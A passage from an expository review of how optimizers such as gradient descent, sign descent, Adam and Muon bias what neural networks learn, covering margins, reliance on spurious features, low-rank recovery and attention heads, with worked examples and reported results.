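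The proof relies on the fact that AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam, started from zero, all reach a solution with equal-sized weights whose signs match the starting gradient, whenever such weights can fit the data. Wilson and colleagues leave out ε, so the failure does not extend to Adam with an ε so large that it behaves like momentum.

The same condition allows a dataset that reverses the result. It still has six positive and four negative examples, but 100 small features now carry the label, each equal to 0.1 times its value. There is also one constant feature equal to 3, and each example has one unique feature, equal to 100 for a positive and 106 for a negative. Equal-sized weights now produce 10 + 3 + 100 = 113 units for a positive and −10 + 3 − 106 = −113 for a negative, so the adaptive methods again fit the data with weights of equal size. On new examples, which have none of these unique features,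 their outputs are proportional to 13 for positives and −7 for negatives, so they classify both correctly.

SGD's solution fails here because it classifies every new example as positive, with outputs of about 0.003 for a positive and 0.001 for a negative. It gives a larger feature a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature's larger value, so the constant feature outweighs the 100 small ones combined. With equal weights, the small features outweigh the constant one because there are so many of them.

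Neither dataset shows that one optimizer generalises better overall. Sign-based updates discard how large a feature is and how consistently it matches the label, which worsens generalisation when the informative feature is the consistent one and improves it when the information lies in many small features.

### From linear models to networks

The margin results partly extend to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis et al., 2024) studies steepest descent with infinitesimal steps and the exponential loss. It proves that any direction the weights approach is the direction of a KKT point of a margin-maximization problem in the optimizer's norm.

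*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers optimizers closer to those used in practice. With a decaying learning rate, momentum methods approximately follow steepest descent. Muon is therefore biased towards KKT points of the spectral-norm problem, while Signum and Adam without ε are biased towards KKT points of the ℓ∞ problem. When Muon is used for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else, the relevant norm combines the two norms. The results are for smooth networks, which excludes those with ordinary ReLU units because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

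These results are weaker than the linear ones because a network's margin problem can have many KKT points, some with a smaller margin than others, while a linear margin problem usually has one best direction. Soudry and colleagues add that many solutions may share the largest margin, in which case some further bias of gradient descent must select among them.

A model with squared weights shows how this can happen. It outputs u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, and its only training example is (1, 1), with a positive label. The output on this example is 1 for every (u₁, u₂) of length one, so all directions tie for the largest ℓ2 margin. Gradient descent multiplies both weights by the same factor at each step, so their ratio stays the same. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), it learns a multiple of 4x₁ + x₂, which labels the input (1, −2) positive. Starting from (0.1, 0.2), it learns a multiple of x₁ + 4x₂, which labels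 that input negative.

Sign descent adds the same amount to both weights, so their ratio approaches one from either start. It learns a multiple of x₁ + x₂, the only function here with the largest ℓ∞ margin, and labels (1, −2) negative from both starts. Over many random starts, gradient descent would learn a wide range of functions on this problem, while sign descent would almost always learn the same one if trained for long enough.

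## Which predictive features Adam, SGD and Muon come to rely on

A network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds can use the bird's shape or the background, because most photographs of waterbirds also show water. Shape is a core feature, meaning it still predicts the label when the setting changes, whereas the background is a spurious feature that predicts the label only as long as waterbirds appear over water. Two networks can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs but rely on these features to different degrees, so they perform differently on unusual photographs, such as one of a duck in a forest.

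In the linear models of the previous section, gradient descent gave large weights to large features, while sign-based updates did not depend on feature size. For networks with hidden layers, researchers mainly disagree about whether SGD learns only simple features where Adam or Muon would also learn more complex ones, and whether that makes SGD more likely to rely on spurious features.

### Three clusters and two boundaries

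Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a problem with two input coordinates and three Gaussian clusters. Negative examples form one cluster on the left, and positive examples form two on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The centres could be (−1.45, 0) for the negatives and (1.05, 1) and (1.05, −1) for the positives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best possible boundary bends around the negative cluster, because a point far above or below the axis is probably positive even if it lies slightly to the left.

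The network has one layer of hidden ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit's two trainable weights can be drawn as an arrow from the origin of the input plane, and the unit is active on inputs whose direction is within 90 degrees of the arrow. The output weights are fixed, with about half the units adding to the network's output and the rest subtracting from it.

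Vasudeva and colleagues proved that under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps), every arrow turns towards the horizontal axis. The adding units point right and the subtracting units point left, so the output depends only on x₁ and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. Under sign descent, only the subtracting units line up with the axis, while the adding units split between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

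The gradient for a unit depends only on the examples on which it is active. For an adding unit, positive examples pull the arrow towards themselves and negative examples push it away. All three clusters move the arrow to the right, while the vertical pulls of the two positive clusters partly cancel. If the arrow points up and to the right at 45 degrees, the unit is active more often on the upper cluster, so some upward pull remains. But with the cluster centres given above, the rightward pull is 4.4 times as strong as the upward pull, so gradient flow reduces the tilt. Once the arrow is at 13 degrees, the rightward pull is 15 times as strong, and the tilt keeps shrinking towards zero.

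Sign descent discards this ratio. It changes both weights by the same amount whenever neither pull is exactly zero, so an arrow that starts pointing upward moves along (1, 1) and one that starts pointing downward moves along (1, −1). For a subtracting unit, the vertical pull is reversed, towards the axis. Successive steps carry the arrow back and forth across the axis, so its only net movement is to the left.

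With equal numbers of upward and downward arrows, the output under sign descent is proportional to

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 ReLU(−x₁)

This is zero along the bent boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. With the centres above, this boundary misclassifies about 10.3% of new inputs, compared with 11.0% for the vertical line.

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that this bent boundary has a lower error than the vertical one, but not under the conditions of their theorem on sign descent. That theorem requires the height of the upper cluster's centre to be between 0.8 and 1.5 standard deviations, while the theorem on errors requires at least 1.6 for round clusters. The example meets the conditions for sign descent, and the bent boundary still has the lower error there, so the result probably holds beyond the conditions they proved it for.

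The theorems also assume unlimited data, very small starting weights for sign descent, and a loss that keeps falling as the weights grow. The clusters overlap, so no boundary classifies every example correctly. The theorems therefore compare the directions that two optimizers approach, not solutions that fit every example.

Gradient descent doesn't always learn a straight boundary here either. Vasudeva and colleagues also studied clusters shrunk to single points, which let them analyse Adam with long running averages. For centres at (−1.25, 0), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, −1), their formulas give about 15% tilted units under gradient descent and about 30% under both sign descent and Adam. Some units are active on only one positive point, so the other positive point doesn't cancel its vertical pull.

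In simulations with 5,000 examples, cross-entropy loss and ordinary Adam, the boundaries had the shapes the theory predicts. At a comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 points higher than SGD's. Other versions of the simulation gave gaps of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. With batches of 50 examples instead of the full dataset, Adam's boundary was less bent, but still more bent than SGD's.

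### What happens when the data are rotated

Adam's bent boundary depends on how the clusters line up with the axes. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) showed this by rotating the same kind of data around the origin. As in the linear models, gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, so its boundary rotates with the data, but sign descent's boundary may not.

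In the example above, the update that gradient descent gives an adding unit never points more than about 14 degrees away from the horizontal, whichever way the unit's arrow points. After a rotation of 20 degrees, the update always points between 6 and 34 degrees above the horizontal. Both of its entries are then positive, so sign descent moves every adding unit along (1, 1) and every subtracting unit along (−1, −1). The network learns the straight boundary x₁ = −x₂, which is 25 degrees away from gradient descent's boundary. The error rates are roughly:

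| Optimizer | Clusters lined up with the axes | Clusters rotated by 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Sign descent | 10.3% | 14.3% |

DePavia and colleagues proved that for any rotation that is not a multiple of 90 degrees, there is a dataset of this type on which sign descent learns a straight boundary that ignores the angle of the data. Smaller rotations require clusters that are further apart horizontally relative to their vertical separation, so the theorem doesn't imply that every tiny rotation of every dataset would change what Adam learns. In simulations of a case the theorem didn't cover, a rotation of 5.6 degrees still straightened the boundaries of both Adam and sign descent. The same happened when they added bias terms and also trained the output weights.

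This result counts against the view that Adam generally prefers richer functions. It is also some of the clearest evidence that an optimizer has a bias of its own. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, rotating the data rotates the function prior and any posterior calculated from it. The architecture's prior therefore can't explain why sign descent learns a bent boundary in one orientation of the data and a straight one in the other.

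DePavia and colleagues could restore the bend by changing the coordinates of the weights. They calculated gradients at randomly chosen weights and averaged the outer product of each gradient with itself. They then used the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as the new coordinate axes, which rotate with the data. Adam learned a bent boundary in these coordinates at each angle they tested, but only when ε was raised from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 3. Raising ε alone gave nearly straight boundaries even on the unrotated data. With both changes, the optimizer differs considerably from ordinary Adam.

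Pixels give images a natural set of axes, but there is no reason to expect a bird's shape to line up with some of those axes and its background with others. The cluster theorems therefore can't predict whether a network trained with Adam will use the shape or the background, so researchers have to test this on images.

### Adding an easy feature to an image

Vasudeva and colleagues made a two-class task from MNIST digits. Images of 0 had a small red patch in one corner, while images of 1 and 2 had a green one. After training two-layer networks with SGD and Adam to the same loss, they swapped the colours in the test images. SGD's network classified 66.6% of these images correctly and Adam's 86%, so Adam's network relied more on the digits.

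SGD's network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for Adam's. Vasudeva and colleagues take this as evidence that SGD learned a simpler function, meaning one closer to linear. However, agreement with the linear model is not independent of accuracy, because with only two classes, a network that correctly labels an image the linear model gets wrong must disagree with the linear model.

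Their second task, Dominoes, used images with an MNIST digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of the training images. The researchers sorted the test images into groups by digit and vehicle and recorded the accuracy on the worst group. They then repeated the test with the digit blacked out. Finally, they refitted the last layer on images in which every combination was equally common, which measures how much information about the vehicle the earlier layers contain. For a standard image network, ResNet-18, the worst-group accuracies were:

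| Test | SGD, 95% match | Adam, 95% match | SGD, 99% match | Adam, 99% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.81% | 14.17% | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.66% | 20.63% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| Last layer refitted | 71.04% | 84.66% | 60.42% | 71.37% |

Guessing would get half of the images right, so Adam's score of 14.17% means that its network still followed the digit on most images in its worst group. At a 99% match, both networks almost always followed the digit. Adam's larger advantage is in what the hidden layers retain, because refitting the last layer on a balanced set of images could recover more from its network. But refitting creates a new function, so the bottom row is only indirect evidence about the function that training produced.

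The third task had 50 inputs, each +1 or −1. Eight of them determined the label, which was positive when the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … of those eight inputs was at least zero. One other input agreed with the label 90% of the time, so a network could reach about 90% accuracy by copying it. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers achieved, SGD reached 89.58% accuracy and Adam 97.87%.

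The researchers again refitted the last layer to see what the hidden layers contained. The refitted outputs had a correlation with the core function of 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. For the spurious input, the correlations were 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Both networks had picked up the spurious input early in training, but Adam's lost much of it later. Calling Adam's network "richer" is slightly misleading in this task, because it had replaced the spurious feature with the core one.

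The gap also depended heavily on the distribution of the starting weights. With PyTorch's default, SGD scored 95.61% and Adam 97.29%, which shrank the gap from about 8 points to less than 2. Changing the distribution improved SGD's accuracy by 6 points, most of the gain from switching to Adam. Adam scored higher than SGD under all four distributions the researchers tried, and its lead was about 11 points when the label depended on nine inputs instead of eight.

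### When the spurious feature is faint

SGD does better than Muon in a similar-looking experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues. They added one pixel to every MNIST image, in a different position for each of the ten digits, so that a convolutional network could identify the digit from the pixel alone. They tested the network on images without the added pixel and on images with the pixel in a different digit's position.

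SGD's network relied almost entirely on the handwritten digit for much of its training, while Muon's started to rely on the pixel earlier. At the end of training, when the two features disagreed, SGD's network followed the digit more often and Muon's followed the pixel more often. SGD could also outperform Adam in this setting. SGD therefore does not necessarily rely most on a spurious feature that is easy to describe, such as a single pixel in a fixed place.

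The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness. SGD reached a higher accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the training pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright enough. Each score is the network's best during training, which an engineer could achieve by stopping at that point. Finding that point requires test images without the spurious feature, which an engineer may not have.

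A linear model with five inputs shows how brightness can reverse the comparison. Suppose four core inputs each equal the label, +1 or −1, and one spurious input equals the label times p. All weights start at zero. Gradient descent gives the core inputs weights in proportion to 1 and the spurious input a weight in proportion to p. Multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions to the output of 4 and p². Sign descent makes all five weights equal, so the contributions are 4 and p. The spurious input's share of the output is then:

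| Size of the spurious input, p | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 69% | 43% |

Gradient descent relies on the spurious input less than sign descent does when that input is fainter than the core inputs, and more when it is brighter. At p = 3, reversing the spurious input changes the predicted label for the gradient descent model (4 − 9 is negative) but not for the sign descent model (4 − 3 is positive).

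Muon would differ from gradient descent in this model only in the length of its steps, because the model has only one row of weights. In a layer with many rows, Muon's evened-out updates should increase the influence of a weak feature and reduce that of a dominant one, as sign descent does here through a different mechanism.

The two sets of results are compatible because SGD relies mainly on whichever feature dominates the gradient. In the cluster problem, the horizontal coordinate dominates, so gradient descent makes little use of the vertical one. The coloured patch probably dominates in a similar way, because it has the same position and colour in every image of a class, while the shape of a handwritten digit varies. With a faint added pixel, the digit dominates instead, so SGD relies on the digit rather than the spurious pixel. Vasudeva and colleagues chose tasks in which the dominant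 feature was spurious, and they acknowledge that a preference for simple features can help in other settings.

The two groups also mean different things by simplicity. For Vasudeva and colleagues, a simple function has a linear or nearly linear boundary. Dragutinović and colleagues are concerned with the order of learning. They draw on a theory of linear networks in which SGD learns the strongest component first while Muon learns all of them at the same speed. To apply it to the digit and the pixel, they gave each feature a hypothetical strength s over time and converted it into a "presence", the share of mismatched images on which the network should follow that feature:

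presence of feature i = sᵢ × min(1/max sᵢ, 1/(s₁ + s₂))

Here max sᵢ is the feature's greatest strength during training. If the strengths end at their maximum values of 3 and 1, the presences are 75% and 25%. For both optimizers, the predicted curves had shapes similar to the measured accuracies. But the researchers assumed the strengths instead of measuring them, so the match supports the theory only as a rough picture. Learning at equal speed explains why Muon's network picks up the pixel early, but doesn't by itself explain why the pixel finishes ahead of the digit.

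### Results on standard benchmarks

Researchers can control which feature dominates in an artificial task, but in ordinary datasets nobody knows this in advance. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the optimizers on four benchmarks designed to reveal reliance on spurious features. Waterbirds and CelebA contain images, and the task in CelebA is to identify blond hair. In MultiNLI, the model must classify how two sentences are related, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic.

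| Benchmark | Spurious feature | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group | SGD, average | Adam, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 71.95% | 73.44% | 85.74% | 86.33% |
| CelebA | Gender | 67.64% | 68.19% | 93.73% | 94.10% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 54.38% | 67.21% | 80.17% | 81.78% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.72% | 69.64% | 72.99% | 83.71% |

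On the two image benchmarks, the worst-group gaps are 1.5 and 0.6 points, smaller than the variation across the four runs, so these benchmarks show no clear difference. The gaps on text are much larger. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also more than 10 points lower, which suggests that SGD trained the network poorly in general. MultiNLI is better evidence of a difference in feature use, because average accuracy differs by only 1.6 points while worst-group accuracy differs by almost 13.

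The tuning favoured Adam on all four benchmarks. For the image benchmarks, Vasudeva and colleagues took SGD's learning rate and weight decay from earlier work, but tried two learning rates and two weight decays for Adam. For the text benchmarks, they tried two learning rates for Adam but only 0.001 for SGD, with and without momentum. They chose the final settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the extra learning rates gave Adam more chances to score well on the reported measure. In their other experiments, they searched over learning rates for both optimizers in the staircase task, but list a single rate for each optimizer in the patch and Dominoes tasks.

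*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite ranking in a much larger search. The researchers trained more than 20,000 models on ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data. They compared SGD and two forms of momentum with the adaptive methods RMSprop and Adam. An automated search chose each optimizer's settings by accuracy on validation data. They varied Adam's ε more widely than engineers usually do, but kept it low enough that Adam did not turn into momentum.

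The best non-adaptive optimizer beat the best adaptive one on 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and network. Some margins were tiny, such as 89.55% against 89.30% on PACS, which includes photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. To pick the best model for each optimizer, the researchers used data from the new test conditions, which an engineer would not normally have. But they also compared momentum and Adam models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Among those with high accuracy, momentum did better under the new conditions on 11 of the 12 combinations.

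Most of these datasets change the style of the pictures or the location of the camera, so a network can fail on them without having relied on a misleading feature. The Backgrounds Challenge is closer to the waterbird example because its test images combine an object with the background of another image. Momentum scored 80.09% on these images and Adam scored 77.90%. Naganuma and colleagues tried only those two optimizers on this dataset because each model took 256 GPU hours.

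Adaptive methods had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, in which the relation between colour and label reverses in the test data. With a small convolutional network, RMSprop reached 89.30% and Adam 73.92%, while the best non-adaptive method reached 40.56%. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the adaptive methods memorised the training images instead of learning to use colour, because they fitted all of the deliberate errors in the training labels. RMSprop's score is also higher than the 85% that the researchers give as the limit for a model that has learned the correct rule, so reliance on the digits' shapes can't fully account for it. Both points weaken the support that the result seems to give Vasudeva and colleagues. The advantage disappeared with a ResNet-20, on which momentum scored 33.50% and Adam 31.47%.

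The two studies conflict most directly on CivilComments, which both used. Naganuma and colleagues' best scores were 60.07% with Nesterov momentum, 57.69% with ordinary momentum, 51.66% with plain SGD and 46.82% with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues got 43.72% with plain SGD and 69.64% with Adam. The studies fine-tuned different language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, and searched over different settings. Adam's score differs by about 23 points between the studies, almost as much as the 26-point gap between Adam and SGD in Vasudeva and colleagues' results. On this benchmark, the model and tuning procedure can apparently matter about as much as the optimizer, and they can reverse which optimizer looks more robust.

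## Low-rank and shared structure under different optimizers

If three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1 and each row is a multiple of the other, the missing fourth entry must also be 1. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning it has only one nonzero singular value. A low-rank matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices, and its missing entries can often be worked out from the known ones.

A two-layer linear network can fill in the table if its two weight matrices, V and U, are trained until their product VU matches the three known entries. The loss doesn't include the fourth entry, so that entry's final value depends on the training method. From very small starting weights, gradient descent fills in a number close to 1. Spectral GD, the simplified form of Muon, fills in −1 if it takes very small steps and its small starting weights line up with the singular directions of the known entries. Both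 networks fit the data perfectly, but gradient descent's table has singular values of 2 and almost 0, while Spectral GD's has two equal singular values of about 1.41.

### One component at a time or all at once

The two optimizers give different answers because they learn the components of a matrix in a different order. Dragutinović and colleagues compare them on a two-layer linear network with complete data, tiny starting weights, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Let s be the singular value of one component of the target matrix, and let σ be how much of it the network has learned. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps,

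dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. A component close to zero therefore grows very slowly at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. This takes time proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong components first. Spectral GD's updates don't depend on the size of the gradient. They increase each component's strength in both layers at a constant rate, so σ = t² until it reaches s at t = √s.

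Suppose two components with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at σ = 0.001. Gradient descent has learned 99% of the strong component by t = 1.6, but only about 2% of the weak one. Spectral GD has learned all of the weak component by t = 1, along with a quarter of the strong one, which it finishes at t = 2.

Both optimizers eventually learn the same matrix from complete data. If entries are missing, gradient descent may stop at a simple solution that already fits the known ones. In the 2 × 2 table, gradient descent's first component grows into a table of four 1s, which fits the known entries, so the second component never develops.

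Learning everything at the same speed helps when some things are rare in the training data. Suppose a linear network has to memorise two unrelated facts, one 100 times as common as the other. Gradient descent takes about 100 times as long to learn the rare fact because its gradient is 100 times weaker. Spectral GD removes this difference in gradient size, so it learns both facts in the same time.

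Dragutinović and colleagues describe two studies that found this advantage in practice. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Muon did better than Adam when training transformers to answer questions about biographies in which some facts appeared more often than others. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers on image classes of unequal size and on short stories, and found that Muon learned the common and rare material more evenly. These results matter because real training runs for a limited time. If training continued until the network fitted everything, the optimizers might still reach the same function, since gradient descent eventually learns the rare fact too in the linear example.

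### Structure shared between tasks

Dragutinović and colleagues also built a task on which the two optimizers do reach different functions after fitting all the data. A network has to map each of four numbers to a particular output vector. The numbers can come from any of seven sources, each of which represents them with its own four vectors, and the answer can go to any of seven destinations. The network has no nonlinearities, and it has a separate input layer for each source, a separate output layer for each destination, and a 64 × 64 hidden layer that they all share.

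The network trains on only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and destination. It could learn one rule for all of them by translating every source into a common code for the four numbers. The hidden layer is also large enough to memorise the 14 pairings separately. SGD and Spectral GD both reduced the training loss to nearly zero, but only SGD's network gave the right outputs on the other 35 pairings. Its hidden layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task requires, while Spectral GD's had a much higher effective rank.

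The explanation draws on earlier work that describes training as a race between solutions. A part of the hidden layer that serves many pairings receives gradients from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a part that serves only one. Spectral GD evens out the updates, which removes this advantage and keeps the shared solution from outgrowing the others.

This is strong evidence that two optimizers can select different interpolating solutions, because both networks have the same architecture and fit the same data perfectly. It is weaker evidence that SGD generalises better, because Dragutinović and colleagues chose a task on which their theory suggested Spectral GD would do badly, and they made the shared rule the correct one. But in their digit-and-pixel experiment, which optimizer did better depended on how bright the pixel was.

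### Attention heads

Attention heads are among the components that a transformer might learn one at a time. A head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to score pairs of positions in a sequence, and the scores determine how much information each position takes from the others.

Dragutinović and colleagues analysed linear attention, a simplified model that omits the nonlinear step usually applied to attention scores. Each training sequence contains several input-output pairs that follow a linear rule, which changes from sequence to sequence, and the model must apply that rule to one more input. Under gradient descent, the heads develop one after another, each handling one direction in which the inputs vary. If the inputs have variance λ in that direction and the head's weights start at size ε, the time before it develops is proportional to 1/(λ²ε). Under Spectral GD, all the heads grow together,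 and for long sequences each finishes in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). If one direction has eight times the variance of another, gradient descent therefore learns it 64 times sooner when the starting sizes are equal, while Spectral GD learns it only twice as soon.

These formulas assume that each head starts aligned with its own direction. In simulations without this assumption, with 20 heads and inputs that varied in two directions, gradient descent used only as many heads as the task needed, while Spectral GD used all 20.

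The researchers tested a more realistic transformer by training it to continue sequences that move by a fixed skip around a circle of the numbers 1 to 8. Starting from 1, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and was trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On a skip of −2, which was not in the training data, the transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well as it did on 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD transformer relied on one head more than the other, while the Muon transformer used both more equally.

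The result held when the researchers added heads or left out a skip of −1 instead. But SGD struggled with smaller heads, and like Muon it failed on the unseen skip when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization (which rescales the activity at each position), or added the fully connected layers that transformers usually contain. Language models normally use all three, so this experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find more shared structure in them. Adam and AdamW failed even in the original setting, so the weakness is not specific to Muon.

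The order in which heads develop can't fully explain the result either, because Muon still failed when each layer had only one head. Introducing the skips gradually didn't help Muon. But switching on the network's weights gradually, in imitation of gradient descent, helped AdamW learn the unseen skip, which supports a role for the order of learning. AdamW's success varied widely with the learning rate.

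### Why Adam depends on hidden coordinates

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studied how well different optimizers recover a low-rank matrix. The target is a 40 × 40 matrix of rank three. The training data are 462 weighted sums of its 1,600 entries, which infinitely many other matrices also match. The model is a product UVᵀ of two 40 × 40 matrices, so it can represent a matrix of any rank.

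Rotating the rows of U and V by the same rotation Q doesn't change the product UVᵀ, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. Singh's rotation therefore changes only the hidden coordinates, and the model starts as the same function, whereas DePavia and colleagues rotated the data, which changes the problem the network has to solve.

Adam's steps still depend on the choice of coordinates, as those of sign descent did in the linear models, because Adam squares each gradient entry separately. If one row of the gradient is (3, 4) and ε is negligible, Adam's first step is along (1, 1). After a rotation that turns this row into (5, 0), the step is along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. So even after a single step, UVᵀ generally differs from its value without the rotation.

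Singh proves that rotating the hidden coordinates doesn't affect the product learned by gradient descent, Muon or Shampoo. The same is true of "scalar-Adam", which divides the whole update by one number based on the average squared gradient. An optimizer that performs steepest descent under a norm has this property if the rotation leaves the norm unchanged. This condition holds for Muon's spectral norm but not for the ℓ∞ norm associated with Adam and sign descent.

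Singh ran nine optimizers from three random starts each until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷. The recovery error is the distance between the learned matrix and the target, divided by the size of the target. Signum is sign descent with momentum, and Adafactor is similar to Adam but stores its squared-gradient averages in compressed form.

| Optimizer | Depends on hidden coordinates | Recovery error | Effective rank |
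|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | No | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | No | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | No | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | No | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | Yes | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | Yes | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | Yes | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | Yes | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The groups did not overlap even in individual runs. The highest error among the optimizers that don't depend on the coordinates was 0.313, and the lowest among those that do was 0.337. Singh chose the learning rate that gave each optimizer the lowest recovery error, so the table shows each method at its best. Choosing it this way would be impossible if the target were unknown. The choice hardly mattered for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a hundredfold range of learning rates.

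### How much of Adam's error comes from the coordinates

Adam differs from scalar-Adam in two ways: it depends on the hidden coordinates, and it gives different weights different step sizes. To study these differences, Singh defined a family of optimizers that divide the update by

(√v̂ + ε)ᵖ (s̄ + ε)^(1−p)

Here v̂ is Adam's average squared gradient for each weight, and s̄ is the square root of the mean of v̂ over all the weights. Setting p = 1 gives Adam, and p = 0 gives scalar-Adam almost exactly. As Singh lowered p from 1 to 0, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 to 0.201. The optimizers in between share Adam's momentum and its use of past gradients, so neither explains the drop in error.

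Another version of Adam used one step size for each row of U and V. Rotating the hidden coordinates mixes entries within a row but not between rows, so this version passes the test while still giving different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, only about 30% of the way from Adam's error to scalar-Adam's. Sensitivity to rotation, the problem described in the title of Singh's paper, therefore accounts for the smaller part of the gap, at least as measured by recovery error. Singh attributes the rest to the unequal step sizes. Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, which weakens gradient descent's tendency to learn strong components first.

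### Exceptions

Muon recovers the matrix only at some learning rates. At rates of 0.03 and 0.1 its error was close to zero, but at 0.003, the rate that fitted the data in the fewest steps, the error was 0.915. Very small steps bring Muon closer to the idealised Spectral GD, which filled in the 2 × 2 table with −1, so the theory would suggest failure at the lowest rate. Learning all components at the same speed doesn't explain Muon's near-perfect recovery at higher rates.

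On larger matrices, from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256, Shampoo with a fixed damping constant did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes, even though Shampoo passes Singh's test. Signum fails the test because it depends on the hidden coordinates, yet it recovered the matrix almost exactly at every size when given a longer schedule of gradually falling learning rates. The test alone therefore doesn't show how well an optimizer will recover the matrix. Singh accepts this and argues that one also needs to know how fast an optimizer grows weak components relative to strong ones.

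Whether Muon or gradient descent does better also depends on the target. Singh added a weak, full-rank pattern to the rank-three matrix and varied its strength. Muon recovered the target better when the added pattern made up less than about 4% of the total energy (the sum of squared singular values), and gradient descent did better above that. The 95% interval for the crossover is roughly 2% to 6%. The exactly low-rank target is therefore a best case for Muon.

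### Removing components as well as learning them

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, offer a possible reason why Muon can learn weak components quickly and still produce a low-rank matrix. Earlier theory concentrated on how components grow. They also calculated how fast an optimizer removes a component that is present in the starting weights but absent from the target, so that s = 0. For a two-layer linear network, the equations are

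Gradient descent: dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)
Muon: dσ/dt = 2√σ sign(s − σ)

Gradient descent needs about 4,950 units of time to shrink an unwanted component from σ = 0.01 to 0.0001, but only 2.3 units to grow a component with s = 1 from 0.01 to half its full strength. Muon eliminates the same unwanted component in 0.1 units and grows the other to half strength in 0.6. Gradient descent therefore keeps the rank low mainly by preventing small components from growing, while under Muon they can grow, but those inconsistent with the data are quickly removed.

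This fits another of Singh's results, in which making the starting weights ten times larger raised gradient descent's recovery error from 0.131 to 0.318, while Muon's stayed close to zero. If gradient descent can barely remove what is in the starting weights, those weights must be small for it to reach a low-rank solution.

Other optimizers combine these behaviours differently. Shampoo starts out like gradient descent, but later its accumulated gradients help weak components catch up and make components that are already large harder to remove. A simplified version of Adam behaves like sign descent or gradient descent depending on ε, as Adam did in the linear models. Sabanayagam and Lucey conclude that optimizers can't be ranked on a single scale of low-rank bias.

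Their equations assume that the network sees the whole target matrix and that its weights stay aligned with the target's components. With complete data, every optimizer that fits perfectly learns the same matrix, so the equations describe how optimizers differ during training. They can't by themselves explain why Muon reaches one perfect fit rather than another in Singh's experiment, where the data don't directly rule out every unwanted component.

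### Real images

Singh also tested the optimizers on incomplete data from hyperspectral images, which record the brightness of each pixel in a hundred or more narrow colour bands. A table with one row per pixel and one column per band has approximately low rank. Singh used each optimizer to fit some of the entries and predict the rest, and compared the solutions at the same training loss.

As the learning rate shrank, scalar-Adam's matrix moved close to gradient descent's, but Adam's did not. On all four images, the distance between Adam's matrix and gradient descent's levelled off at roughly 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different learning rates. Adam therefore followed a different path from gradient descent, rather than the same path at a different speed.

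Neither gradient descent nor Adam was consistently better at predicting the hidden entries. With each method at its best learning rate, gradient descent's error was 7.6% lower in one comparison and Adam's was 11% lower in another. Several other comparisons showed no clear difference. The optimizer clearly changed the learned matrix on these images, but its effect on accuracy depended on the image and on how many entries were visible.

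### Transformers that start as the same function

The query and key matrices of an attention head have the same hidden symmetry as U and V. Applying the same rotation to both leaves every attention score unchanged. Singh used this to make pairs of transformers with different weights that computed the same function, apart from rounding errors. Each transformer had two layers and learned to add numbers modulo 47 (to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 47). Both transformers in a pair trained on the same data in the same order.

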